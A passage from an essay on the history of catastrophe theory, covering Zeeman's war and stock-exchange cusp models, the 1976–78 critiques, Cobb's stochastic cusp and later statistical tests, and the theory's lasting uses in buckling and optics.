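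x⁵ − dx³ − cx² − bx = a

Here a and b are again the normal and splitting factors, c is the bias factor and d is the butterfly factor. With b = −2, c = 0 and d = 3, the stable states at a = 0 are −1.41, 0 and 1.41, which one can read as surrender, negotiation and war.

Suppose that a government is at war and the parameter a slowly falls. At a = −0.31 the war state disappears, and policy drops from 1.24 to −0.16, close to the centre. This compromise lasts until a = −0.66, when it disappears too and policy drops from −0.51 to −1.52. The country leaves the war in two steps, with a period of negotiation in between. If a then rises again, the jumps come at 0.31 and 0.66. If b rises above zero while a and c stay at zero, the middle valley that represents compromise becomes a peak, and a negotiating government has to move to one side or the other.

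This picture is more realistic, but it requires two more control factors. Zeeman explained that the butterfly factor makes a compromise more stable and that the bias factor tends to destroy it. He held both constant in his drawing of the war model and gave neither a political meaning. Unless somebody says beforehand what they stand for, a historian can explain every negotiated peace by a high butterfly factor and every failed negotiation by a low one. Zeeman also wrote that three modes of behaviour determine the butterfly just as two determine the cusp. This repeats the mistake about bimodality, since a country may contain three camps whose positions do not depend on threat or cost.

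### The critique of 1978

Sussmann and Zahler used the war model as the main example in their *Behavioral Science* critique. They argued that invoking catastrophes only restated the fact that jumps occur, that the hypotheses were ambiguous, that the models used no deep mathematics, and that simpler tools would work just as well.

Zeeman's remarks about cost support the charge of ambiguity. He said that a nation may escalate a war as costs rise, but may surrender suddenly if they rise beyond some limit. The simplest cusp cannot produce both behaviors. If threat and cost replace rage and fear in the dog's equations, a country with k = 1 escalates and never surrenders, just as that dog never fled. A country with k = 2 softens from the start and then surrenders.

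No other value of k gives escalation followed by surrender. For any fixed x, the equation x³ − bx = a describes a straight line in a and b. Raising the cost at a constant threat also moves a and b along a straight line, and two different straight lines cross at most once, so policy cannot take the same value twice on the upper sheet. But a country that escalated and then surrendered would have to repeat a value, because policy always softens just before it falls off that sheet.

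Zeeman's claim can be made to hold by bending the axes or by letting the threat grow along with the cost for a while. The classification theorem allows either, but the words "threat" and "cost" give no basis for choosing between them. It is also unclear whether "cost" means the lives a country has already lost or those it expects to lose, and people who have suffered heavy losses sometimes want to fight on because of them.

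Other modellers kept the jumps but attributed them to different causes. Rummel's *A Catastrophe Theory Model of the Conflict Helix, with Tests* treats conflict and cooperation as two equilibria. In his model, a gap between expectations and power provides the energy for a jump, and a minor event triggers it. A cusp is compatible with both his factors and Isnard and Zeeman's, so choosing between them requires evidence about wars.

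The complaint about deep mathematics is also mostly right. Ordinary calculus was enough to derive the cusp and the size of the delay from the bell curves above. Thom's theorem adds only that the cusp would survive if the curves were slightly lopsided, which matters because no public forms two perfect bell curves. The theorem could not have produced the 59 or the 98.7 per cent, the figures that cast doubt on the government's behaviour in the model. Elementary mathematics is not a fault in a model, so Sussmann and Zahler's point matters only where a modeller relies on a difficult theorem to make easy assumptions look well supported.

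Political theorists already had a simpler tool. In 1948 the Scottish economist Duncan Black showed that if voters prefer policies closer to their own favourite, the median voter's favourite can defeat any other policy in a majority vote. Suppose m = 2 and hawks make up 60 per cent of the public. A government that moves only in small steps stays near −2 if it began as dovish. A government that chooses the most popular policy goes to 2. One that follows the median voter settles at about 1.04, in the middle range that the cusp rules out. As the share of hawks grows from 40 to 60 per cent, the median moves from −1.04 to 1.04, quickly but without a jump.

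These three rules use the same opinion curve but predict different government responses to it, so regular polls during a crisis could distinguish between them. The evidence would favor Isnard and Zeeman's rule if a government kept a policy that a shrinking minority preferred, then abandoned it at about the time that minority stopped forming a separate peak. A poll showing only that the country had split into hawks and doves would not favor their rule, since all three assume that split.

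## The stock market crash model and its later statistical tests

Stock exchanges keep better records than prisons or governments do, so researchers can compare a model of a crash with thousands of days of prices. Zeeman proposed such a model in *On the unstable behaviour of stock exchanges* (1974), the first published application of catastrophe theory to economics. The model was qualitative, and statisticians took several more years to work out how to test a cusp model against data.

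### Speculators and the crash

In *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics* (2003), the economist J. Barkley Rosser writes that Zeeman divided traders into two groups. Fundamentalists estimate what a share is worth, then buy it when the price is below their estimate and sell it when the price is above. Chartists follow trends, buying when prices rise and selling when they fall.

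Excess demand for shares is the normal factor, and the proportion of the market held by speculators is the splitting factor. The behaviour variable is the rate at which the share index rises or falls, so a bull market lies on the upper sheet of the cusp and a bear market on the lower one. The numbers below come from the standard cusp and are only illustrative. The splitting factor, b, is measured from the cusp's tip, so a negative value means that there are few speculators.

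| Excess demand (a) | Speculators (b) | Rate of change (x) | State of the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.42 | long-term investors dominate and the index rises slowly |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.81 | speculators have joined and it rises fast |
| −1 | 3 | 1.53 | demand has weakened, but the index still rises |
| −2 | 3 | jumps from 1 to −2 | the crash |
| −2 | −1 | −1.00 | speculators have left and the fall slows |
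| 0.5 | −1 | 0.42 | low prices have brought investors back |

In Zeeman's model, the market crashes by falling off an edge of the folded surface but recovers by going around the tip of the cusp. Zeeman explained this difference by feedback from the index to the controls. A falling market discourages speculation, and low prices eventually attract long-term investors. By the time demand returns, there are too few speculators for the market to have two stable states, so it recovers smoothly. Rising prices then bring the speculators back.

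Zeeman's model improves on Thom's hunting predator, whose path Thom drew by hand, because Zeeman gave a reason for each movement of the controls. The feedback also makes the market repeat the same cycle, which no gradient system can do, so the market as a whole has no potential. Only the quick adjustment of x to the current a and b follows one.

Zeeman also concluded that a market with more speculators has a worse crash. Such a market also goes longer before it jumps, as does a prison with more alienation.

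Using a rate of change as the behaviour variable causes a difficulty. On 19 October 1987 the S&P 500 share index lost 20.5 per cent. If falling at that rate had been a stable state, the index would have lost two-thirds of its value in a week, but it rose the next day. To end the fall that soon, the feedback would have had to act within hours, yet a control factor is supposed to change slowly. The market had also drifted downwards after peaking in August 1987, and a gentle decline in a market with many speculators lies in the cusp's inaccessible middle. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger had noticed similar periods of decline before many crashes, and in 1997 Rosser extended Zeeman's model with the butterfly catastrophe to explain them.

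### Objections to the traders

The critics objected mostly to the chartists. In 1977 Zahler and Sussmann called the model unscientific because its chartists lacked rational expectations, meaning they did not make the best use of the available information. Weintraub (1983), in *Critique and comment. Zeeman's unstable stock exchange*, argued that chartists would need demand curves that slope upwards. He cited the economist George Stigler's 1948 argument that nobody had ever found a real case of such a curve. Weintraub also saw no evidence that traders expect tomorrow's price to depend on past prices.

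Rosser replied that when the price rises, chartists expect further rises, so their whole demand curve shifts outwards rather than staying fixed while they move along it. He thought the insistence on rational expectations reflected the fashion of the 1970s. In 1986 Fischer Black suggested to the American Finance Association that markets contain "noise traders", and the 1987 crash made the idea respectable. Economists now use many models with fundamentalists and chartists, and increasingly cite Zeeman's.

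I think Rosser was right that a model can be scientific even if some of the people in it are foolish. But the rational-expectations objection has a stronger form than the one he dismissed. If traders could measure a and b and knew where the edge was, they would sell before the market reached it, and the crash would come earlier. The model can therefore warn of a crash reliably only if few traders act on the warning.

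Rosser compared the history of catastrophe theory to a speculative bubble and argued that economists had undervalued the theory after it fell out of favor. In the decade before 2003, leading economics journals published hardly any papers that mentioned it. He granted that claims for the theory had been exaggerated, that the critics of the prison measures were mostly right, and that many economic models have no potential function. But he thought other models were sound, and he emphasized Hal Varian's 1979 model of the business cycle.

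In Varian's model, national income adjusts quickly, the capital stock adjusts slowly, and investment is an S-shaped function of income. As capital accumulates, the investment curve shifts until the high-income equilibrium disappears and income drops. Varian then made spending depend on wealth. Wealth became the splitting factor of a cusp, which allowed him to distinguish short recessions from long depressions. The jumps follow from an assumption about investment that economists can check, so the model's plausibility does not depend on Thom's theorem.

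Varian's example supports Rosser's claim that economists should judge such models one at a time. It is less clear how much they lost by dropping the theory. Harré and colleagues report that it never gained a lasting following in economics. Yet economists had kept much of its mathematics without using its name. Rosser observed that models with several equilibria and sudden jumps had become too common to list.

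### Cobb's stochastic cusp

Casetti (1997), in *Catastrophe Models and the Expansion Method*, blamed much of the hostility to the theory on simplistic early applications that nobody had designed for statistical estimation. The cusp equation predicts an exact value of x, and real data never match it exactly. From 1978 the statistician Loren Cobb and his colleagues dealt with this by adding random pushes to the motion:

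dx = (a + bx − x³)dt + s dW

Here dW stands for the random pushes and s for their strength. Let p(x) be the probability density of finding the system near x in the long run. The slope of the potential V moves the system towards the valleys, and the noise spreads it out again. In the long run these two flows balance at every x:

(a + bx − x³)p = (s²/2) dp/dx

The bracket is minus the slope of V, so the solution is

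p(x) = C exp(−2V(x)/s²)

where C makes the total probability 1. The peaks of this stationary density lie exactly over the valleys of V. Zeeman had simply drawn his likelihood curve for the dog, and Cobb's equation gives a reason for one.

To fit the density to data, a researcher writes the controls a and b as weighted sums of n measured variables and finds the weights that make the observations most probable. Each control has a constant and n weights, and the behaviour scale has a zero and a unit, so there are 2n + 4 numbers to estimate. The researcher then fits rival models, including a straight line and a logistic curve. The logistic curve, which the Dutch researcher Pascal Hartelman proposed as a rival in 1997, can rise very steeply but never jumps.

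The density depends only on the present values of a and b, so it contains no hysteresis. Cobb's method assumes that the system has run long enough that its starting point no longer matters. With a = 0, b = 3 and s = 1, the system settles within a valley in about 0.2 units of time, but takes about 130 units on average to cross to the other valley. If the noise is half as strong, crossing takes about 100 million units, and the controls would have to stay constant for much longer than that before the density applied. A system with weak noise therefore shows hysteresis but does not follow Cobb's density, and noise strong enough to make it follow the density also makes it cross too often to show much hysteresis.

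For the same reason, shuffling the days in a data set while keeping each day's measurements together would not change the fit Cobb's method gives. The method therefore cannot detect a jump between two peaks, although it can find the peaks.

The peaks also depend on the measuring scale. If a questionnaire squeezes strong opinions together at both ends, the answers can have two peaks even when the opinions have only one. Such stretching changes the shape of a density but makes no difference in Thom's theorem. Hartelman developed a version of the method that avoids this problem.

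### Beating a straight line

Ordinary linear regression assumes that the observations scatter around the line in a bell curve. If the scatter has some other shape, a cusp model can therefore fit the data better than the regression does, even when the data contain no sudden jumps.

Suppose that 1,000 people's answers are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and no measured variable predicts them. The best bell curve has a log-likelihood of about −870. A cusp density with a = b = 0 has one of about −789, although it has one peak and no more adjustable numbers than the bell curve. Researchers often treat a difference of 2 or 3 as evidence, so a difference of 80 is enormous. The best cusp density fits even better, and it has two peaks although the answers have none. The two peaks appear because the density has to match both the average square and the average fourth power of the answers, which requires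 a positive b when the answers are evenly spread.

If a catastrophe model fits better than a straight line, that shows only that the line, together with its bell curve, describes the data badly. It does not show that the system has a potential, that anything jumps, or that the modeller has found the right causes. A logistic curve is a stronger alternative for the average behaviour, but if it also assumes a bell-shaped scatter, it too will fit the evenly spread answers badly. A mixture of two bell curves would be a fairer comparison, because it allows two groups without assuming any movement between them.

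Researchers sometimes also report how much of the variance a cusp model explains. When the density has two peaks, one convention uses the peak on the same side as the observation as the prediction, so the prediction depends on the value it is supposed to predict. In the same way, assigning 0.8 to every positive value of a standard normal variable and −0.8 to every negative value explains 64 per cent of the variance, although this method cannot forecast anything.

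### The dispute over regression

The American psychologist Stephen Guastello offered a simpler method in 1984. He measured behaviour twice, as z₁ and z₂, and used ordinary regression to predict the change:

z₂ − z₁ = c₀ + c₁z₁³ + c₂z₁² + c₃Bz₁ + c₄A

A and B are the measured normal and splitting factors. If the cubic term matters and the equation explains more of the variance than a linear one, the researcher counts this as support for a cusp. Psychologists could do this with software they already had. Unlike Cobb's method, this one uses the order of the two measurements.

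Ralph Alexander and three colleagues argued in *Psychological Bulletin* in 1992 that the method could produce strong support for a cusp from random numbers or from data generated by a linear model. This can happen because z₁ appears on both sides of the equation. People who score high by luck the first time will usually score lower the second time, so z₁ predicts the change even when nothing about the people has changed.

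The size of the effect can be calculated for two independent random numbers, z₁ and z₂, drawn from the same standard normal distribution. The cubic term, z₁³, alone explains 30 per cent of the variance in z₂ − z₁, and its coefficient is −0.2, which is negative, as a cusp requires. With 100 people, this result would far exceed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A linear model that predicts the change from A and B but omits z₁ explains none of the variance. Adding z₁ to the linear model reverses the comparison, because z₁ alone explains 50 per cent.

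Guastello defended the method in the same journal, and it remained in use. His test is informative only if the linear model it is compared with includes the first score, and even then a cubic term may reflect a nonlinearity other than a cusp. He raised a similar objection to GEMCAT, another method of fitting cusps. According to Rosser, he thought it had too many parameters and was therefore prone to false positives.

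### Inflation, crashes and house prices

In one of the first economic tests, Fischer and Jammernegg (1986) applied Cobb's density to inflation in the United States from June 1957 to June 1983. They placed the tip of a cusp at about 7 per cent unemployment and 7 per cent expected inflation. As Rosser describes their result, the economy jumped to the upper sheet in 1973–74, came back down, jumped up again at the end of 1977, and returned gradually around the tip after 1980. The model is elaborate for so few jumps, and each jump has other possible explanations, such as the rise in oil prices for the one in 1973–74.

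In *Can a stochastic cusp catastrophe model explain stock market crashes?*, Barunik and Vosvrda (2009) made the first attempt to fit a stochastic cusp to share prices. They expected the cusp to fit the crash of October 1987, which they attributed to forces inside the market, but not the crash after the 11 September 2001 attacks. They measured speculation with the put/call ratio, which compares options that pay off when prices fall with options that pay off when prices rise. For the fundamentalists, they used trading volume, the volume of rising shares relative to that of falling shares, a bond index and the previous day's return. If all five measures enter both controls, the cusp has 14 parameters to estimate and a linear model has 7, so they also used two criteria that penalise extra parameters.

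The results matched Barunik and Vosvrda's expectations. The 1987 returns had two peaks, and the cusp fitted them better than rival models did. For 2001, signs of two states were much weaker and the rival models fitted better. A method biased towards the cusp would have chosen it both times, so the contrast is some evidence for their account. But there were only two crashes, and they knew the history of each before they started. A cusp also doesn't need an internal cause. Zeeman wrote that any event could precipitate a crash if it reduced demand enough, and a terrorist attack can do that.

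Cobb's method also requires noise of constant strength, but share prices move much more in some months than in others. Barunik and Kukacka (2013), in *Realizing stock market crashes*, corrected for this by estimating each day's volatility from the trades within it. They squared the returns over short intervals, added them up, and took the square root. They then divided each day's return by that day's volatility and fitted the cusp to the result. In almost 27 years of American data, they found signs of two states in the first half but could not confirm a cusp in the second, which includes the financial crisis of 2008.

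This is the most careful of the stock market tests, and it gives Zeeman only partial support. Dividing each day's return by its volatility may also remove some of what he wanted to explain. Suppose almost all of a day's movement comes in a single jump. The return and the volatility are then almost equal in size, so the ratio is about −1 for a fall, whether prices fell 2 per cent or 20. A period with many such days would show two peaks, near −1 and 1, even if there were no cusp. Barunik and Kukacka's derivation excludes this case by assuming that prices move continuously, which is a strong assumption for crashes.

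In *Can a stochastic cusp catastrophe model explain housing market crashes?*, Diks and Wang (2016) fitted the cusp to house prices, which change more slowly than stock prices, in the United States, Japan, Britain, the Netherlands, Sweden and Belgium. They compared Cobb's method with Euler discretization, which uses the cusp equation to predict each value from the previous one in a single short step. Cobb's method described the long-run distribution of prices better, while Euler discretization predicted the next value better. If the cusp equation were exactly right and the records long enough, both methods would give the same parameters. Their disagreement suggests that the records are too short or the equation is wrong, and a researcher who used only one method would not have noticed it.

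### Sudden changes of attitude

In psychology, Han van der Maas, Rob Kolstein and Joop van der Pligt applied the cusp to political opinion in *Sudden Transitions in Attitudes* (2003). In their data, 1,387 Dutch people rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that the government should force companies to share their profits with workers as much as with shareholders. Left-right position was the normal factor, and involvement in politics, measured by twelve questions, was the splitting factor. If the cusp applies, people who care little about politics should hold views across the whole range, while those who care a lot should be firmly for or against. Van der Maas and his colleagues preferred the cusp to the linear and logistic models.

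The idea is plausible, and the prediction about involvement is more specific than bimodality alone. But the respondents answered only once, so the data cannot show anyone changing their mind. Two groups whose members never change their views would produce the same peaks. Five-point scales also end abruptly on both sides, which can favour the cusp for the reason given above.

Perception provides a better test, because an experimenter can move the control in both directions. *Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks* (2026) lists depression, visual perception and attitude change among the cusp's uses in psychology. In one illusion, two dots flash at opposite corners of a rectangle, and then two flash at the other corners. Viewers see the dots move either sideways or up and down. When the experimenter slowly makes the rectangle taller and then shorter again, viewers tend to switch between the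 two motions at a different shape in each direction. This is hysteresis in a single person, which a one-time survey cannot show.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still find cusp models hard to fit and to compare with other models. *Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks* describes a framework that treats the stable states as separate groups and, when measurements are repeated, allows people to switch between them. Because the version for repeated measurements uses the order of the observations, it can distinguish people who stay in one of two states from people who move between them.

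*A Novel Nonlinear Fertility Catastrophe Model Based on Thom's Differential Equations* (2025) applies Cobb's density to population studies, to look for sudden changes in birth rates. Its test relies on the claim that positive values of b go with catastrophic events, and so treats testing the significance of the two controls as testing for catastrophes. A positive b is necessary but not sufficient for two stable states, so the researcher also has to check whether 27a² is less than 4b³, allowing for the uncertainty in the estimates of a and b.

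*Reconstructing ecological community dynamics from limited observations* (2025) makes less restrictive assumptions. It estimates from many short records how fast a system tends to move at each value of x and how strong the random pushes are there, without assuming a cubic equation. It uses the cusp only to generate artificial data for checking the method. Because the true equation is known for these data, the check can include systems with one stable state as well as two.

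The tipping point between the two states was hard to locate, as equally acceptable estimates could put it in very different places. The calculation of how long a system stays in one state keeps only the estimates that agree with the average on that location, so the resulting range leaves out part of the uncertainty. Economists could still borrow the check on artificial data by simulating 27 years of share prices with occasional jumps but no cusp, applying Barunik and Kukacka's method, and counting how often it finds two states.

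## The dispute of 1976–1978 and its effects

Loren Cobb published his method for fitting a cusp to data in 1978, when the public argument about catastrophe theory was nearly over. For two years, critics had attacked models that almost nobody had tested, and defenders had few measurements to use in response.

Catastrophe theory was already well known outside mathematics. *Science News* ran a feature on it in October 1974, and *Newsweek* followed in January 1976, three months before Zeeman's article in *Scientific American*. Many readers probably heard about it from journalists before they saw the mathematics.

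### From *New Scientist* to *Nature*

One of the first public objections came from James Croll, an engineer at University College London, who published "Is Catastrophe Theory Dangerous?" in *New Scientist* in June 1976. Croll worked on buckling, one of the theory's best examples. Engineers already had a good theory of buckling, which Warner Koiter had developed in the 1940s, so they had less use for a new one than psychologists did. A few weeks later Jonathan Rosenhead, an operational researcher, discussed the prison model in the same magazine.

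Héctor Sussmann, a mathematician at Rutgers University, already knew the theory well when he attacked it. He had published a 42-page article, *Catastrophe theory*, in the philosophy journal *Synthese* in 1975. *Catastrophe Theory: A Preliminary Critical Study*, which he wrote in 1976 for the Philosophy of Science Association, covers only political science, sociology and economics. It discusses only one example of Thom's applied work, so Zeeman's models of prisons, war and the stock exchange were the obvious targets. It cites the *Newsweek* article and *Social Sciences as Sorcery*, Stanislav Andreski's polemic against academics who present ordinary remarks as science.

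Gina Kolata, a reporter at *Science*, brought the criticism to a much larger readership. She interviewed many experts for her April 1977 article, "Catastrophe Theory: The Emperor Has No Clothes". Earlier that month, *Science News* had run a feature called "Catastrophe Theory: The First Decade". *Science* printed four letters about Kolata's article in June, and one from Sussmann in August.

In October 1977 Zahler and Sussmann published their case in *Nature*. They now attacked the biological models as well as the social ones, and concluded that the theory had accomplished nothing significant in either field. The biological models were in one way easier to criticize. Critics could compare Zeeman's 1972 equations for the nerve impulse with a working model that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley had published in 1952 and fitted to measurements on squid, but they had no comparable model of a prison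 riot.

*Nature* published six letters in reply under the heading "In Support of Catastrophe Theory". They came from Zeeman, the embryologist Ruth Bellairs and colleagues, Ian Stewart, the physicist Michael Berry, John Guckenheimer and the biologist Alexander Woodcock. Thom and another correspondent added letters later in the same volume. Embryologists and a physicist defended the theory, but none of the named correspondents was a criminologist, a political scientist or an economist.

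Sussmann and Zahler's longest critique appeared in *Synthese* in 1978. It ran to a hundred pages, which let them examine individual models in more detail than they could in *Nature*. A seven-page version on the social sciences appeared in *Behavioral Science*. Stephen Smale's review of Zeeman's selected papers, also published in 1978, in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*, probably did more damage among mathematicians. Zeeman could not easily dismiss Smale as an outsider, because he probably owed much of his own interest in dynamical systems to Smale.

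### Three charges

People who say that the critics "refuted" catastrophe theory tend to conflate three charges: that the mathematics was wrong, that the models were bad, and that the publicity was excessive. Any one of these can be true without the other two.

None of the main critics disputed Thom's theorem. Sussmann and Zahler accused Zeeman of drawing conclusions from it that did not follow, and Smale objected to extending a result about a small neighbourhood to a whole surface. Sussmann and Zahler were right about the two sentences in *Scientific American*, but Rand and Saez's 2023 proof showed that they had overstated their case in *Nature*.

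Sussmann and Zahler's main charge was bad modelling, and it was most damaging to the prison model. According to Rosser, the modellers used the Gartree records for 1972, measuring alienation by adding punishments to segregations, and tension by adding sickness, applications to the governor and welfare visits. They then read two cusp surfaces into the scattered points. The tension measure treats one day of flu as equal to one welfare visit, and nobody had shown that either was a sign of tension. Rosser, who thinks economists were unfair to the theory, accepts most of this criticism.

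In 1978 Sussmann and Zahler made a more general argument, that one can fit any surface to a set of points, so a local estimate can never confirm the shape of the whole surface. Rosser rejected this because it would rule out tests of every nonlinear model in economics. His objection is fair up to a point, since economists don't abandon a curve just because others would also fit. They fit it to some of the data and see how well it predicts the rest. Catastrophe modellers can do the same, but in 1978 hardly any had.

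Smale and Kolata argued that catastrophe theory had been overpublicized. Smale thought its advocates had given both mathematicians and the public a false picture of what it could do for the sciences. This criticism fits Zeeman much better than Thom, who had compared the theory's practical prospects with those of psychoanalysis. Zeeman included caveats in *Scientific American*, but journalists were more likely to repeat his sweeping claims.

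Sussmann and Zahler also complained that some of the key papers had appeared in conference proceedings without peer review. Rosser finds this complaint petty in retrospect. Lack of peer review is not evidence that a model is false, and the stock exchange and prison models had both appeared in academic journals.

The Russian mathematician Vladimir Arnold mocked both the modelling and the publicity by applying the cusp to scientists, with technique and enthusiasm as the controls and achievement as the behaviour variable. In this model, according to a review of the 1984 English edition of Arnold's *Catastrophe Theory*, a catastrophe can follow if enthusiasm grows faster than technique. Arnold labelled the two sheets of his surface "geniuses" and "maniacs". The joke works because his model has as much evidence behind it as the model of self-pity. The defenders also used satire, and Rosser mentions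 a 1979 piece mocking Sussmann and Zahler by "Fussbudget and Snarler".

### Attempts at a fair verdict

Guckenheimer was well placed to judge the dispute. In his 1973 review of Thom's book, he had pointed out a gap in the theory's account of motion, and in 1977 he wrote one of the letters of support in *Nature*. In 1978 he published "The Catastrophe Controversy" in the *Mathematical Intelligencer*, which Rosser counts among the more balanced accounts. These positions are consistent, since one can think that Thom had found something important about bifurcations and also that it was only part of what a modeller needs to know.

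Michael Deakin, a mathematician at Monash University and one of the four people who wrote to *Science* in June 1977, reviewed the social and biological applications in 1980. He distinguished the mathematical theory from what he called a new and controversial methodology that had become allied with it, and set out to assess the arguments one by one. The works he cited include studies of proteins losing their shape and of the revival of cities in medieval Europe, as well as one titled "Class, Caste, the Curriculum Cycle and the Cusp Catastrophe". Chemists can heat a protein and measure how much of it has unfolded, but it is hard to say how anyone would measure a curriculum cycle. The applications varied so much that any single verdict on "applied catastrophe theory" would have been unfair to some of the people working on them.

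### The letters of 1994

The dispute came up again in the 1990s, after Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn proposed a clearer separation between speculative and proven mathematics and used Thom's career as one of their cautionary tales. Zeeman and Thom both replied in *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"* (Atiyah and colleagues, 1994), and their letters are very different.

Zeeman called Jaffe and Quinn's account misleading. He wrote that Thom's work on singularities was firm, and that Thom had identified the unsolved steps and pushed others to prove them. He quoted Bernard Malgrange, who had credited Thom with proposing one of Malgrange's main theorems and overcoming Malgrange's initial scepticism. Zeeman added that his own book contained a complete proof of the classification. These points are a good answer to anyone who thought the mathematics was loose. He also claimed "hundreds of successful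 scientific applications". He wrote that the controversy was short-lived, partly because the critics were not scientists. He described them as journalists and mathematicians who did not know the science and only partly understood the mathematics.

Some of this fits the record. Kolata was a journalist, and Sussmann, Zahler and Smale were mathematicians. But Croll was an engineer writing about engineering, and Lewis Wolpert, whose objection Thom had called perfectly valid, was a biologist. Sussmann had published 42 pages on the theory, so it is hard to believe that he did not understand it. Smale had won a Fields Medal, but that does not make him right. In *Controversy in science* (1993), Zeeman explained what he took to be Smale's mistakes, and the proof of 2023 gives Zeeman some support on this point. The main exchange was short-lived, lasting only about three years, but Zeeman wrote a 26-page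 reply 15 years later.

The "hundreds" are harder to check, because Zeeman gave no list in the letter and did not say what he counted as success. His ally Stewart had been more careful in an overview he wrote for a 1983 report to the US Navy. Stewart called the methods used in physics "successful and sound", but described most of the social science models as qualitative and speculative. He said that more researchers were now testing their models against data, though there were not many such papers. So Zeeman's figure could be right if most of the successes were in physics and engineering. But Sussmann and Zahler accepted that the theory had uses in those fields, so the figure would not then answer their criticism.

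In his letter, Thom agreed that Jaffe and Quinn had described him fairly accurately. He wrote that the mathematicians around him had kept his work acceptably rigorous until 1958, but that after the Fields Medal he gave way to his natural tendencies, with "eventually disastrous" results. He still thought mathematics could be useful in biology in a qualitative way. But he called papers of that kind "babies without parents" because mathematicians did not read them and biologists could not follow them, which left them "practically unread".

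Two other letters in the collection are relevant, although neither is about catastrophe theory. James Glimm, an applied mathematician, argued that work between two disciplines has to meet the standards of both. By that rule, a complete proof of the classification theorem does not make an untested model of a dog a successful application. Morris Hirsch, of Berkeley, was more generous. He thought that using mathematics to tell a story about a real system was harmless and even indispensable, provided that the validation came from experiment. This may be the best defence of Zeeman's models. By Hirsch's standard, the model of the fish with two perimeters is more interesting than the model of self-pity because someone could have measured the perimeters.

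### What declined and what carried on

According to Rosser's survey of economics, the dispute had lingering effects that gradually weakened support for catastrophe theory. The survey mentions more than ten applications published between 1979 and 1987, including Hal Varian's model of the business cycle. The popular account is that the theory died at once. *The Crash of Catastrophe Theory* (Szpiro, 2006) calls the *Synthese* critique devastating and says that one day the theory was simply gone from the scholarly literature. Szpiro's own dates make this doubtful, since he places the theory's rise to fame in the 1970s and 1980s and the critique in 1978.

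A 1979 technical report from the Navy's personnel research centre called the theory conceptually rich and said it was far too early to dismiss it. The Office of Naval Research then paid for the review to which Stewart contributed, *Catastrophe Theory: State of the Art and Potential Applications* (Johnson and Lacher, 1983). Johnson and Lacher consulted mathematicians, statisticians and university administrators, among them Zeeman and Cobb. They saw no need for the Navy to fund the general theory, which the National Science Foundation was already supporting, and little reason for anyone to fund the elementary theory, because it was essentially complete. They wanted five to ten years of support for statistical work, where they said almost nothing had been done.

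For the social sciences, Johnson and Lacher recommended three to five years of support, but only for projects that would collect data. Applicants would have to name their variables, argue that the model was plausible, and explain which variables they could measure and how. Johnson and Lacher warned against proposals that confused the model with reality, discussed Thom's theorem naively, or promised to solve a major problem with little effort. Much of this list resembles Sussmann and Zahler's criticisms. Zeeman and Stewart were in the group that helped to produce the report, which is good evidence that the critics' arguments had had an effect and that the defenders had accepted some of them.

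Mathematicians continued the work, mostly under other names. Stewart charted about twenty extensions of the theory from the previous decade, with labels such as "singularity theory", "imperfect bifurcation" and "symmetry-breaking". In 1983, Guckenheimer and Philip Holmes published a textbook on bifurcations that became standard. In Rosser's view, the theory's standing fell least among mathematicians, partly because they had never rated it as highly as others had.

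Zeeman's career did not suffer much, at least in Britain. He gave the Royal Institution's televised Christmas Lectures in 1978, the year of Smale's review. According to the London Mathematical Society, he won its Senior Whitehead Prize in 1982 and later became its president. MacTutor quotes his list of favourite applications, which includes anorexia, animal behaviour and economics, but not prisons or war. Thom seems to have taken the decline harder. Rosser mentions reports, made after Thom's death in 2002, that it had left him somewhat depressed and withdrawn. Both sides of an encyclopedia debate, *Does catastrophe theory represent a major development in mathematics?*, quote his remark that catastrophe theory is dead. But in interviews quoted in Solving for Pattern, he said he took the charge of offering "only a metaphor" as a compliment, because in some areas there had been nothing before.

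### Arguments or fashion

The pattern of decline partly fits the view that the critics' arguments caused it by themselves. On that view, the theory should have declined most where the arguments were strongest, and the uses in physics and engineering, which the critics accepted, did last. The Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco, still makes the same distinction in its glossary. It lists capsizing ships and collapsing bridges among the applications, and calls the theory's success with animals and prison riots less convincing.

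Psychology, one of the critics' main targets, stayed fairly open to the theory, while economics, where some of the models were better founded, almost abandoned it. Economists also avoided the theory's name. Rosser cites a 2003 paper by Wagener that uses catastrophe theory without naming it. The theory's reputation can explain this avoidance, but the arguments against it cannot, because an objection to a model's assumptions is just as strong whatever the model is called. Rosser thought that no ambitious young economist would dare to mention the theory except in ridicule or a remote footnote. The science writer John Horgan later called it the supreme example of an intellectual fad, in a list that also included cybernetics, chaos and complexity. Thom had worried in 1977 that his theory might "have the same fate as cybernetics".

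Fashion had also helped the theory rise, so its supporters had little reason to complain that fashion alone had turned against them. Some people left for good reasons unrelated to Sussmann and Zahler. By 1983, few important theorems about the seven elementary catastrophes were left for a young mathematician to prove. Chaos offered many more open problems, and Thom's list did not help with these because a system that only moves downhill on a potential cannot be chaotic.

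## Optics, buckling and cell differentiation, where the method lasted

Even Sussmann and Zahler accepted the theory's uses in physics and engineering, so its accounts of a buckling beam and the bright curve of light in a coffee cup are a good standard for judging its models of dog aggression and prison riots. Living cells are a harder case because nobody can write down an energy for a cell's chemistry. Since 2012, biologists and mathematicians have instead fitted landscapes to cells and used them to predict the results of experiments, though some of the predictions failed.

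### A beam and a cup of coffee

The simplest model of a buckling beam has two rigid rods of length 1, joined end to end by a sprung hinge of stiffness h. A force P squeezes the ends together, and a small force F pushes the hinge sideways. When each rod tilts by an angle x, in radians, the total energy is

V = 2hx² − 2P(1 − cos x) − F sin x

The first term is the energy in the spring, and the other two are the work done by the forces. If x is small and P is close to 2h, setting the slope of V to zero gives

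x³ − 3(P/h − 2)x = 3F/(2h)

This is the standard cusp, with b = 3(P/h − 2) and a = 3F/(2h). The mechanics determines which force is the splitting factor, which is the normal factor, and what units they have. The rods buckle when P reaches 2h. An engineer can calculate in advance that at 1 per cent above that load the rods will rest about 14 degrees to one side, and that a sideways force of about a five-hundredth of P will make them snap across.

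Thom's theorem is useful here because no real beam is perfectly straight. A slight bend or an off-centre load changes V in unmeasured ways, but near the tip of the cusp these changes only shift a and b a little. Some thin-walled structures have the cusp upside down, so they collapse instead of coming to rest at an angle. For them, the formula 27a² = 4b³ implies that an imperfection eight times as large reduces their strength by four times as much. Koiter had already found this rule without Thom, so the theorem mainly explained why it was so general.

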